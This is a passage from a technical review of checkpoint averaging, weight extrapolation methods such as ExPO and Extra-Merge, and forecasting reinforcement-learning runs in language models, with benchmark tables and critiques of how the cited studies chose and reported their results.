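The team also averaged checkpoints from inside the decay phase, using models with 13, 100 and 150 billion weights. Early in the phase, the average scored about as well as the model did at the end, and for the larger models it sometimes scored higher. Tian and colleagues saw no benefit with their 16-billion-weight model. Model size might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

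An experiment by Tian and colleagues gives clearer evidence for averaging. They split a training run into two branches at 10.2 trillion tokens and trained each on another 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text. In one branch they decayed the learning rate, and the model reached a mean score of 62.67 over 41 benchmarks. In the other they kept the learning rate constant, and an equally weighted average of the branch's checkpoints reached 63.95.

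| Category | Decayed | Averaged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.06 | 70.22 | 1.16 |
| Language | 67.78 | 68.67 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 57.49 | 58.81 | 1.32 |
| Code | 64.88 | 65.58 | 0.70 |
| Professional knowledge | 53.46 | 56.04 | 2.58 |
| All 41 benchmarks | 62.67 | 63.95 | 1.28 |

The averaged model scored higher on 28 benchmarks and lower on 13. Its largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices, where it scored 33.3 and the decayed model scored 24.8. Random guessing would score about 25. GPQA accounts for more than half of the gain in professional knowledge and about a sixth of the overall gain.

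The paper's abstract gives larger numbers: 3.5% on MATH (competition mathematics), 2.9% on HumanEval and 5.5% on MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects). They look like percentage points, but the detailed results suggest that they are relative increases:

| Test | Abstract | Decayed | Averaged | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.5% | 48.3 | 50.0 | 1.7 | 3.5% |
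| HumanEval | 2.9% | 79.9 | 81.7 | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.5% | 43.3 | 45.2 | 1.9 | 4.4% |

Only the MATH figure matches exactly. The main text reports gains of "up to" 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the same three tests, which also exceed the values in the table. The overall gain of 1.28 points is safer to quote because it follows from the published scores.

Even that figure may overstate the benefit of averaging. For each method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest mean score on the benchmarks themselves. With averaging, they could also choose among several window lengths, and the best of many candidates tends to score higher by chance alone.

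The decayed run may also have been a weak baseline, because its learning rate started falling as soon as the better data arrived. If this decay follows the 1-sqrt schedule to zero over 400 billion tokens, its updates are equivalent to about 133 billion tokens at the full rate. An equal average of the last twelve checkpoints, 25 billion tokens apart, keeps all the updates from the first 125 billion tokens and about half of those from the remaining 275 billion, or roughly 260 billion tokens' worth in total. In the river-valley picture, the averaged model has moved about twice as far downstream on the new data. A run that kept the full rate for 300 billion tokens and decayed over the last 100 billion would have been a stronger baseline.

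Another experiment in the paper is consistent with this explanation. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, Tian and colleagues started a decay lasting 100 billion tokens and compared the result with an average of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion. With no switch to better data, the two methods gave very similar scores.

The advantage from the main fork survived fine-tuning. The researchers trained both models in the same way to follow instructions, and the one that started from the average had a mean score of 64.07, compared with 62.90 for the one that started from the decayed model. Its largest lead was in language, at 84.78 compared with 81.12, but more than half of that lead came from a single test of what pronouns refer to. Its code score was slightly lower, at 57.95 compared with 58.23.

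### Training time on the AlgoPerf benchmark

Averaging can also save training time. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* measures this saving with AlgoPerf, a benchmark that records how long a training algorithm takes to reach a demanding target score on each task. The study covers seven tasks: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical images, classifying photographs, making predictions from graphs, translating text, and recognising speech with two networks. None is language-model pre-training, though translation comes closest.

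The baseline was NadamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, with a decaying learning rate and the settings that had worked best in earlier AlgoPerf experiments. The researchers added either an equal average of the most recent checkpoints or an exponential moving average. They tuned only the averaging and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

The averaged models reached the targets in 78% of the baseline's steps on average. Training the whole suite to its targets took an estimated 636 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) without averaging, 548 with the equal average and 540 with the exponential one. The two averages reduced GPU-hours by 14% and 15%, less than the 22% reduction in steps, probably because the tasks that took the most GPU-hours had smaller reductions in steps.

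Averaging checkpoints has a similar effect to decaying the learning rate, so the averaged model can reach the target while the run's learning rate is still high. This shortens training only if the developer knows the target in advance and stops training when the averaged model reaches it.

When the researchers fixed the number of steps instead, the gains were small. The loss on click prediction fell from 0.1237 to 0.1235, and only translation improved noticeably. Language-model developers usually want the best model they can train with a fixed amount of compute, so this second comparison is closer to their situation.

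Averaging reached the target sooner at every learning rate the researchers tried, so the savings did not depend on careful tuning of the baseline. It also helped Shampoo, a more sophisticated optimiser, on the translation task. The best window was around 1% of the training budget. For a run of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 100 billion, similar to the windows in the language-model papers.

The study also tested whether averaging could replace learning-rate decay. With a constant learning rate, averaging did worse than decay on every task except medical imaging, where results varied a lot between runs. On the click and graph tasks, it still reached the target, but later. Combining the two worked best. These results apply only to averaging methods that leave the training run unchanged. Some newer optimisers use the average to compute each update, and the study suggests that replacing the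 schedule completely may require one of these.

This seems to contradict the results from ByteDance and from Tian and colleagues, but part of the disagreement comes from how each study measures success. AlgoPerf scores a model on held-out data for the task it trained on, while the language-model papers emphasise separate benchmarks. Tian and colleagues also found that real learning-rate decay did better than averaging on language-modelling loss, which is closer to the AlgoPerf measure.

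### Two model reports from 2026

South Korea's SK Telecom built A.X K2, which has 688 billion weights, 33 billion of them active, and released the average of its last six checkpoints. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, averaging consistently gave a stronger model than any of the individual checkpoints averaged. The description of the averaging step gives no scores, so the size of the gain is unknown. The developers also found it better to include the router's weights in the average. The router is the part of a mixture-of-experts model that decides which weights process each token.

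In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe Soofi S, a model with 31.6 billion weights, 3.2 billion of them active. They chose a single checkpoint as the base model for their evaluation.

The learning rates at the end of training may explain why averaging was more attractive for A.X K2:

| | A.X K2 | Soofi S |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00022 | 0.001 |
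| Rate at the chosen checkpoints | 0.000022 | 0.00001 |
| Fraction of the peak | one tenth | one hundredth |
| Chosen model | average of six checkpoints | one checkpoint |

In a simple quadratic valley, the excess loss from bouncing is roughly proportional to the learning rate when the steps are small. If it is 0.02 at the peak rate, it falls to about 0.002 at a tenth of the peak and 0.0002 at a hundredth. Averaging six independent checkpoints removes five sixths of this excess, so it would lower the loss by about 0.0017 at a tenth of the peak rate and 0.00017 at a hundredth. The real values are unknown, but the calculation shows how a longer decay reduces the gain from averaging.

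After training Soofi S on 1.58 trillion tokens at the low constant learning rate, Droste and colleagues decayed the rate further, to zero, over about 0.3 trillion tokens. They discarded the result because it brought no clear improvement on benchmarks. Since averaging imitates decay, it would probably have gained little at that point too.

The gain for A.X K2 may also have been modest. Its checkpoints were only 25 steps apart. At a low learning rate, that is probably too few for the random movements in their weights to be independent, so averaging would cancel less of them. The two models also differ in size, data and batch size, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation.

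### Which developers average checkpoints

A.X K2 is the clearest recent case of a developer releasing an averaged base model and describing the recipe. The ByteDance team names two earlier examples, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, but says their technical reports mention the technique without explaining it in detail.

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* reports that DeepSeek kept an exponential moving average of DeepSeek-V3's weights but still decayed the learning rate. A leading developer therefore found averages worth computing, but this doesn't show that they can replace decay. The paper lists a 2025 language model by Geiping and colleagues, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, as another example of averaging.

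ByteDance and Ant Group have both published experiments with checkpoint averaging on their own large models. ByteDance tested models with up to 200 billion weights, and Ant Group's Ling team worked on the study by Tian and colleagues. These experiments show serious interest in the method, but they don't show that either company uses it in the models it releases.

### What averaging offers when scores stay the same

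Averaging removes the need to plan the learning-rate decay in advance. With a conventional schedule, the developer has to decide when the decay starts, how many tokens it covers and how steeply the rate falls. Tian and colleagues point out that if more data arrives after the decay has begun, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and design a new decay.

Soofi S shows how hard this planning can be. Droste and colleagues decayed the learning rate over about 5 trillion tokens, a fifth of the training up to that point. They judged the curve still relatively steep at the end, so they trained on the additional 1.58 trillion tokens at a low constant rate and then ran the final decay that they later discarded.

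Averages can also forecast how well a model would perform after decay. In Tian and colleagues' experiment at five points of a long run, the real decays used 500 billion tokens of additional training, while the averages used existing checkpoints. A developer can use such forecasts to judge whether a run is going well or to compare two training-data mixtures. The forecasts are likely to be more accurate for benchmark scores than for loss, where averaging fell short of real decay.

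An averaged model can also serve as the starting point for the next stage of training. The ByteDance team calls this PMA-init, after "Pre-trained Model Average", its name for checkpoint averaging. It first tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on about a trillion tokens. Starting from the averaged model gave a slightly lower loss early in training on new data, but the difference later disappeared, and the final benchmark results were about equal overall.

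The team then fine-tuned a model with 150 billion weights. With the same learning rate, starting from averaged weights raised its score on LiveBench, a broad test with regularly updated questions, from 50.5 to 52.0, and its score on the company's own reasoning test from 32.1 to 34.0. Its GPQA score fell from 55.2 to 54.0. The team could not reproduce gains of this size with other models, but found no harm. PMA-init therefore takes little extra compute to try but does not reliably improve the finished model.

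Fine-tuning from the average ran more smoothly, with less variation in gradient size and fewer loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss from which a run sometimes never recovers. This led the team to test whether averaging could repair a failed run. Provoking such a failure in a large model would cost too much, so the team trained a 3.3-billion-weight model at a deliberately excessive learning rate until the loss spiked and did not recover. It then averaged three checkpoints from before the failure and resumed training from the average. The new run passed the point of the spike and continued normally.

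The experiment shows that this kind of restart can work, but it compares the restarted run only with the failed one. It doesn't test the alternative of resuming from a single checkpoint saved before the spike, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from averaging. The result also may not hold for large models, where a spike may have other causes, such as faulty hardware.

A mixture-of-experts model works best when its router spreads tokens evenly among the groups of weights, called experts, that it chooses from. Tian and colleagues also found that the averaged model spread tokens more evenly than the decayed one, which could matter in later training. In the decayed model, the busiest expert in each layer received on average 60% more tokens than an even split would give it, and the least busy received 32% fewer. In the averaged model, the figures were 55% and 20%. The researchers argue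 from statistics of the weight matrices that decay makes a model less adaptable and that averaging preserves more of its capacity to learn. Their fine-tuning results are consistent with this, but the averaged model was already ahead by about the same margin before fine-tuning began.

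## How to extrapolate beyond a trained checkpoint

Extrapolation assumes that if training improved a model by moving its weights in some direction, moving them a little further will improve it again. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, turned this into a simple method for chat models, which they called ExPO. It needs the weights from just before preference training, $\theta_0$, and the weights from just after it, $\theta_1$:

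$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The number $\alpha$, which is the same for every weight in the model, sets the length of the extra step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that preference training raised from 1.00 to 1.10 becomes 1.15. In task arithmetic terms, ExPO multiplies the task vector of preference training by $1 + \alpha$.

Zheng and colleagues got the idea from interpolation. When they mixed the weights of the starting and trained models, the mixture usually scored between the two. They then treated the trained model as if it were itself a mixture, on a line between the starting model and an unknown better one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the trained model would be two thirds of the way to the better one. Only testing can show whether a better model lies on that line.

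### Why a longer step can help

Let $\Omega(\theta)$ be a score for how well a model's answers match human preferences, and write $\Delta\theta$ for the change $\theta_1 - \theta_0$. For a small extra step, the slope of the score at the trained model predicts the result:

$$\Omega(\theta_1 + \alpha\,\Delta\theta) \approx \Omega(\theta_1) + \alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The last term multiplies each weight's change by the slope of the score for that weight and adds up the results. For example, if a model has two weights with slopes 2 and −1, and training raised them by 0.10 and 0.05, the sum is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the predicted gain is 0.075. The change in the second weight lowers the predicted score, but the change in the first raises it by more.

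The argument assumes that the sum is positive at $\theta_1$, meaning that training stopped while the score was still rising in the direction the weights were moving. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: preference training usually penalizes moving far from the starting model, and it learns from judgements of whole texts, which give little information about how each weight should change. If training had already reached the best point along the line, the slope there would be zero and extrapolation could only lower the score.

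### How far to go

The slope does not determine how long the step should be. Suppose the score along the line is a parabola that peaks at 1.4 times the distance training covered. Then $\alpha = 0.4$ gives the best score. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the new model is as far past the peak as the trained model was short of it, so the two score the same, and any longer step gives a model worse than the trained one. Steps up to twice the best length are therefore safe, but the developer knows neither length in advance.

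Developers try several values of $\alpha$ and test each resulting model. Scores tend to rise and then fall as $\alpha$ grows. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for reinforcement learning too, where extrapolation from the first 300 steps worked best at about three times that distance. Scores fall partly because the direction becomes outdated. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) compares predicted weights with the weights that real training reached, and finds that longer forecasts had larger errors in direction and overshot the distance by more.

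A second limit is that ExPO also amplifies unwanted changes. Preference training may make answers longer as well as more useful, and ExPO multiplies both effects by the same factor.

### Twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve public chat models with between 1.8 and 70 billion weights. For each model, they tried different values of $\alpha$, generated answers to the questions in a development set, and kept the value whose answers got the highest mean score from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences. This reward model had not been used to train any of the twelve. Seven of the twelve did best at 0.5, the largest value tried, so a larger $\alpha$ might have helped them more.

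The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and estimates which is better. Since this judge tends to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate that corrects for the bias. All twelve models improved on it, by between 0.3 and 4.5 percentage points. Their scores on school mathematics were less consistent:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
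|---|---|---|
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 21.2% → 25.7% | 62.6 → 59.4 |
| internlm2-7b | 18.3% → 22.7% | 27.1 → 30.5 |
| llama3-8b-iter | 36.0% → 37.8% | 67.3 → 59.6 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 13.2% → 14.0% | 11.4 → 27.3 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 4.0% → 4.3% | 30.4 → 31.2 |

GSM8K scores rose for six of the twelve models and fell for the other six. The model with the highest length-controlled win rate, llama3-8b-iter, lost nearly eight points. The large gains came from the two Zephyr models, which had started very low, so extrapolation may have uncovered an ability they already had. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, nine models fell and two rose, but no score changed by more than 0.8 points. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose for all twelve, by 2 points on average. Zheng and colleagues say that general benchmark performance improved slightly overall, which is fair for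 the averages but doesn't reflect the losses in mathematics.

These results support only the claim that ExPO raises win rates with the kind of judge used in the tests. Some of the gain came from longer answers. The mean gain in win rate was 4.4 points without the length correction and 2.1 points with it. For internlm2-20b, the correction reduced the gain from 10.1 points to 2.4. The correction is a statistical estimate and may not remove every advantage of a longer answer.

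### Training on a fifth of the preference data

A controlled experiment tested whether extrapolation can stand in for training. Zheng and colleagues started from one fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights, which had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%. They trained copies of it on different shares of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. They then applied ExPO to each copy:

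| Share of data | Win rate after training | Win rate after ExPO | Chosen $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 25 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.3 |

After ExPO, the model trained on 20% of the data scored four points above the fully trained model without ExPO. It scored only 1.1 points above the fully trained model with ExPO, too small a lead to show that less data is better. With $\alpha = 2.5$, its weights ended 3.5 times as far from their starting point as training had moved them, so ExPO accounted for most of the distance. For the 5% model the factor was 26, far outside the range where a first-order argument can be trusted, yet the model still improved.

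In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) refer to 20% of the training steps instead of 20% of the data. The two are equivalent in the 2024 experiment because each model made one pass through its data with the same batch size.

A developer could also move the weights further by raising the learning rate or training for more passes over the data. Zheng and colleagues tried each with the 20% data. The reward score rose but stayed below the best score that ExPO reached from the original settings, and ExPO gained less when it started from these new models. ExPO may have had an unfair advantage because it used the development set to choose $\alpha$, so they also gave the 20% model extra training on that set. This raised its reward score from 4.37 to 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08.

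The 40% model's result is harder to explain. After ExPO, it did worse than both the 20% model and the fully trained one. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to favor longer answers regardless of quality. The preferred answers in the training data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, and even a very small $\alpha$ made this model's answers much longer. But the fully trained model was trained on all of the same data and more, and it gained 2.8 points from ExPO, compared with 2.0 for the 40% model. Differences between individual training runs could explain some of this.

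The reward model and AlpacaEval also rank the models differently. After ExPO, the 10%, 40% and 100% models had almost identical reward scores of 5.82, 5.80 and 5.81, but their AlpacaEval win rates were 16.3%, 16.6% and 20.2%. A value of $\alpha$ that suits one judge may therefore not suit another. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also does the judging in AlpacaEval. The experiment therefore shows that ExPO can amplify what a model has learned about GPT-4's preferences, but human raters might see less improvement.

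### Which pairs of models give a useful direction

ExPO works best when the second model was trained directly from the first. Zheng and colleagues tested four other combinations, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and none of them benefited:

- Two fine-tuned models with different base models collapsed easily, as one would expect without a low-loss line between them.
- A base model and its fine-tuned version gave a direction that lowered the reward score.
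- Two fine-tuned models from the same base gave no gain.
- Neither did two versions of Google's Gemma that had each been through preference training.

In the last two cases, the newer model may be better than the older one without being a continuation of it. The score along the line between them can peak before the newer model and already be falling there, so a step past the newer model lowers it further.

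*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found a similar difference with two models that generate test scenarios, one tuned for realism and the other for difficult, adversarial situations. Extrapolating along the line from one to the other quickly made the models unstable. Adding larger multiples of the task vectors was much more stable and changed the behaviour in the intended direction.

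Moving along the line between two separately tuned models can still be usable, although it may replace one kind of failure with another. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) studies coding models trained by reinforcement learning with stricter and looser checks on their programs. Extrapolating past either of two such models by half the distance between them hardly changed the share of problems solved. In one direction, fewer programs exceeded their resource limits but more gave wrong answers, and the opposite happened in the other direction. Extrapolating further made the outputs collapse. The shorter extrapolation is still useful to a developer who cares about running time.

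### Later tests on ordinary fine-tuning

Despite the poor result for a base model and its fine-tuned version, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, applied ExPO to exactly that kind of pair. They fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4, then extrapolated from the base through the fine-tuned model. They measured success with tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, where Zheng and colleagues had used a preference score. The means of five tests for the first fine-tuned version of each model were:

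| Base model | Fine-tuned | Extrapolated | Largest gain on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 67.60 | 70.92 | 16.6 points, GSM8K |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 69.61 | 71.52 | 12.8 points, GaoKaoBench |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.78 | 42.20 | 7.3 points, HumanEval |
| Mistral-Nemo | 48.58 | 48.79 | 2.4 points, HumanEval |

GaoKaoBench consists of questions from China's university entrance examination. For each of the first three models, the whole gain in the mean came from a single test, and the combined score on the other four stayed level or fell. The Qwen2 base model scored only 22.3 on GSM8K, so much of its later improvement may come from answering in the right form. Three of the four models lost 0.4 to 0.8 points on the general-knowledge tests.

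Lin and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from five values using the same tests on which they reported the results, which favours the extrapolated models. Their paper also mistakenly lists the mean score of a second version of Mistral-Nemo before extrapolation as 45.53, but the five scores average 48.53. Extrapolation therefore lowered the mean slightly, to 48.41, rather than raising it by almost 3 points as the printed figures imply.

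Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, used a cleaner design. They fine-tuned chat models for two passes over a small training set, taking the checkpoint after the first pass as $\theta_0$ and the one after the second as $\theta_1$. They chose the step length using questions that were not in the final test. They tested the models on Chinese legal questions, school mathematics and logical reasoning. Extrapolation raised the mean accuracy of DeepSeek-7B-Chat from 49.76% to 50.48%, and that of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct from 52.17% to 53.12%. DeepSeek's mathematics score fell by 0.17 points, while its logic score rose by 1.67.

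These gains of less than one point are the most believable estimate for ordinary fine-tuning, because no test question influenced the choice of $\alpha$. Tao and colleagues gained a little more by amplifying the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and extrapolated models. This raised DeepSeek's score to 50.79%, but it requires running both models for every answer.

ExPO can also improve models that don't write text. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) applies it to a reward model and reports a rise from 93.7 to 94.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

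### Extra-Merge: average first, then extrapolate

Two checkpoints from the middle of pre-training are a poor basis for extrapolation because, at a high learning rate, the difference between them is largely due to bouncing, which extrapolation magnifies. Let $E$ again be the excess loss that bouncing adds to a single checkpoint. Extending the line through the two latest checkpoints by one more interval gives the newest a coefficient of 2 and the one before it a coefficient of −1. If the bounces are independent and the valley walls are quadratic, the excess loss becomes $(2^2 + 1^2)E = 5E$.

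Zhou and colleagues therefore average before they extrapolate. Their method, Extra-Merge, has four steps:

1. Save checkpoints at a fixed interval and, each time a new one arrives, average the most recent ones. For GPT-2 Small they averaged eight at a time.
2. Take the four latest averages and compute their first principal component, which is the direction in which they differ most. Orient it so that it points from the second-latest average towards the latest.
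3. Measure how far apart the last two averages are along this direction, and use a tenth of that distance as the trial step.
4. Starting from the latest average, move forward one trial step at a time and measure the loss on validation data, meaning text kept out of training. Stop when the loss rises above its value at the starting point, and keep the position with the lowest loss.

For example, if the last two averages are 0.4 apart, each trial step is 0.04. The paper's appendix describes a different search, with eleven fixed step sizes from 0 to 2, so anyone repeating the work has to choose between the two descriptions.

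Finding the direction from four averages takes ten products between pairs of weight lists, which is about as much arithmetic as averaging ten checkpoints. Testing takes far more arithmetic, as it does with averaging.

A simplified version shows why averaging protects against the noise. Two neighbouring averages of eight share seven checkpoints, so they differ by one eighth of the difference between the newest checkpoint and the one that just left the window. If we add that change to the newer average to extrapolate one more interval, the newest checkpoint's coefficient rises from 1/8 to 1/4, the dropped checkpoint gets −1/8, and the other seven stay at 1/8. The excess loss from bouncing is then about $0.19E$, compared with $0.125E$ for the plain average and $5E$ for the same extrapolation from two raw checkpoints.

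The same example suggests that some of the gain may come from catching up with the latest checkpoint. The average of eight lies three and a half intervals behind that checkpoint, so moving it forward by one interval still leaves it two and a half intervals behind. Moving it the full three and a half would raise the excess from bouncing to about $0.62E$. An extrapolated average can therefore lie outside the range of the other averages without being further downstream than training has already reached.

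### Does one direction dominate?

To justify the method, Zhou and colleagues analyzed five successive checkpoint averages from late in the training of GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion weights. In every model, the first principal component accounted for more than 94% of the variance between the averages. The variance between unaveraged checkpoints was spread over several directions.

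They also prove that, in a straight river valley, the first principal component points close to the river's true direction when movement downstream is large compared with the remaining noise. The ratio of movement to noise grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints in each average and to the square of the stretch of training that the averages cover. Doubling that stretch therefore helps more than doubling the number of checkpoints, until the stretch is long enough for the river to bend.

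The 94% figure is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing cannot create a dominant direction, because a random walk with no preferred direction would stay equally spread out after averaging. That is true of the spread of many random walks taken together, but they measured five points from a single path. In a space with millions of dimensions, the steps of a random walk are almost exactly perpendicular to each other. From this we can calculate that the first principal component of five successive points would account for 65% of their variance.

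Averaging eight positions at a time straightens the path further, because each move between averages repeats seven eighths of the previous move. The first component's share then rises to about 96%. Weights wandering at random could exceed 94%.

The better evidence is that validation loss falls along the chosen direction. Extra-Merge reached a lower loss than both the latest checkpoint and the plain average for three GPT-2 models and two LLaMA models. It also worked for GPT-2 Small trained with Muon, an optimiser whose updates differ considerably from Adam's. As the learning rate decayed, the plain average gradually lost its advantage over the latest checkpoint, but the extrapolated model kept a lower loss.

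The search chose the step length using the same validation loss that the paper reports. This matters little for the GPT-2 models, because a single step length chosen on about 10 million tokens of text is unlikely to score well just by chance. A chance result is more likely when the step length is chosen on a few thousand benchmark questions.

### The Pythia-12B result

To test the method on a larger model, Zhou and colleagues used public checkpoints of Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, from training steps 130,000 to 140,000. They measured accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, two of school science (ARC) and two of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and PIQA):

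| Test | Latest checkpoint | Equal average | Extra-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 31.66 | 32.21 | 32.76 |
| ARC-Easy | 69.74 | 70.08 | 70.58 |
| HellaSwag | 49.98 | 50.10 | 50.14 |
| PIQA | 76.12 | 75.90 | 76.38 |
| Mean | 56.88 | 57.07 | 57.47 |

Averaging gained 0.19 points and extrapolation another 0.40. But Zhou and colleagues used the mean score to guide the search, so they chose the step length on the same questions they used to measure the gain. If the search included a step of zero, as the list in the appendix allows, the result could not have been lower than the plain average, and any forward step that raised the mean would have guaranteed a gain. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on new questions.

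The gain is small enough that it could be due to luck. Suppose ten candidate models are equally good and their mean scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest-scoring one will on average appear 0.3 points better than it is. In a real search, neighbouring candidates give mostly the same answers, so the bias is probably smaller. The paper doesn't include the question-by-question results needed to estimate it.

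Extra-Merge beat the plain average on all four tests, but its 0.55-point lead on ARC-Challenge amounts to about six of the 1,172 questions. Its lead was only 0.04 points on HellaSwag, which is the least noisy of the four because it has around 10,000 questions.

The paper also lists only eleven checkpoints, although four successive averages of ten would require thirteen, so either the averages were smaller or some checkpoints came from outside the stated range. The loss measurements on smaller models make it plausible that Extra-Merge helped Pythia a little, but 0.40 points is not a reliable estimate of the gain. Zhou and colleagues could check the estimate with the same public checkpoints by choosing the step length on one set of questions and scoring the model on another.

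## How to extrapolate a reinforcement-learning run from its first steps

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is slow because at every step the model must write many complete answers before a program can check them. Several studies report that the weights move in almost a straight line during RLVR. If they do, a developer could run the first part of the training, extrapolate the weights along that line and skip the rest.

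Most of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the checking program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO converts each reward into a score by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong answer less likely, in proportion to these scores. It therefore also discourages sensible steps in wrong answers and reinforces mistakes in answers that end up right.

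### How straight the path is

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* fits a straight line to the values each weight takes over a run. It measures the fit with $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. $R^2$ is 1 for a weight that changes at a constant rate, but it still averages about 0.44 for a weight that wanders at random, because a random path usually ends up some distance from where it began.

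The study describes 12 RLVR runs and one ordinary supervised fine-tuning run, which trains on given answers. The RLVR runs cover three algorithms and Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In each of the 12, the median $R^2$ was between 0.73 and 0.87, and at least 70% of the weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. These figures exclude weights that never changed.

The models' outputs also changed steadily. The team took a fixed set of solutions written by the starting model and measured the probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every token in them. The logarithm of that probability followed a straight line about as closely as the weights did. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely.

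In the supervised run, the median $R^2$ was only 0.43, about what random wandering would give. The comparison with the main RLVR runs is loose, because the supervised run used a different model, different data and a learning rate a thousand times higher.

### Why noisy rewards might give a steady direction

The study attributes the straight path to noise. GRPO's scores carry little information about any single token, so one step's gradient is mostly noise. Over many answers the noise cancels, leaving a push towards patterns that recur in successful answers, while rare patterns have little effect. Since the frequent patterns change little from step to step, the weights drift in a stable direction.

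The researchers tested three other explanations:

- *Small updates.* Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had a mean $R^2$ above 0.7, and a tenfold higher learning rate left the median at 0.84, although the model became much worse at mathematics.
- *The optimiser.* AdamW, the usual optimiser, smooths successive gradients. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't, gave a median of 0.81.
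- *Earlier fine-tuning.* This might have placed the weights in an unusually flat region. A run that started directly from a pre-trained model had a median of 0.87, the highest of all.

They then added noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the training signal for some tokens, so that training made those tokens less likely. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58, but fell again with still more noise. This is direct evidence that noise can straighten a path, but 0.58 is well below the RLVR values, so noise is probably only part of the explanation.

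The study also gives a proof for a simplified version of GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct and let $v$ be the average gradient that makes the starting model's correct answers more likely. While the weights stay near their starting point, the gradient is approximately

$$g \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v.$$

The direction $v$ is fixed, and its coefficient only goes from 0.5 to 2 as $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The proof assumes that the gradient for any given answer hardly changes as the weights move. Under that assumption, supervised fine-tuning would also follow a straight line, since it averages the same kind of gradient over a fixed set of answers. The theorem therefore can't explain why RLVR is straighter, and it doesn't account for noise.

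How far the weights move may matter more than the study suggests. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that supervised fine-tuning moved the weights ten to a hundred times as far as reinforcement learning did. The tenfold increase in learning rate covers only part of that range.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* also argues that the straight path supports the view that RLVR mainly strengthens abilities the model already has. That seems too strong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that during RLVR a model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all of 256 attempts, and lost the ability to solve others. Steady movement of the weights is compatible with either outcome.

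### AlphaRL: forecasting from accuracy

Cai and colleagues proposed one of the first methods for using this regularity. They start with the change that training has made to a weight matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simpler matrices, each with rows that are all multiples of one row. The largest of these is the rank-1 part. When they kept only the rank-1 part of every change and scaled it up to the size of the whole change, the models reached on average 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. For models trained with supervised fine-tuning, many more parts were needed.

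Their forecasting method, AlphaRL, fits a line between the rank-1 parts of early checkpoints and those checkpoints' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It then works out which rank-1 part would correspond to the final accuracy. They tried it on an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, using the first 40% of each run. The scores are means over six tests:

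| Algorithm | Checkpoint at 40% | AlphaRL from 40% | Full run | Share of the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 | 66% |
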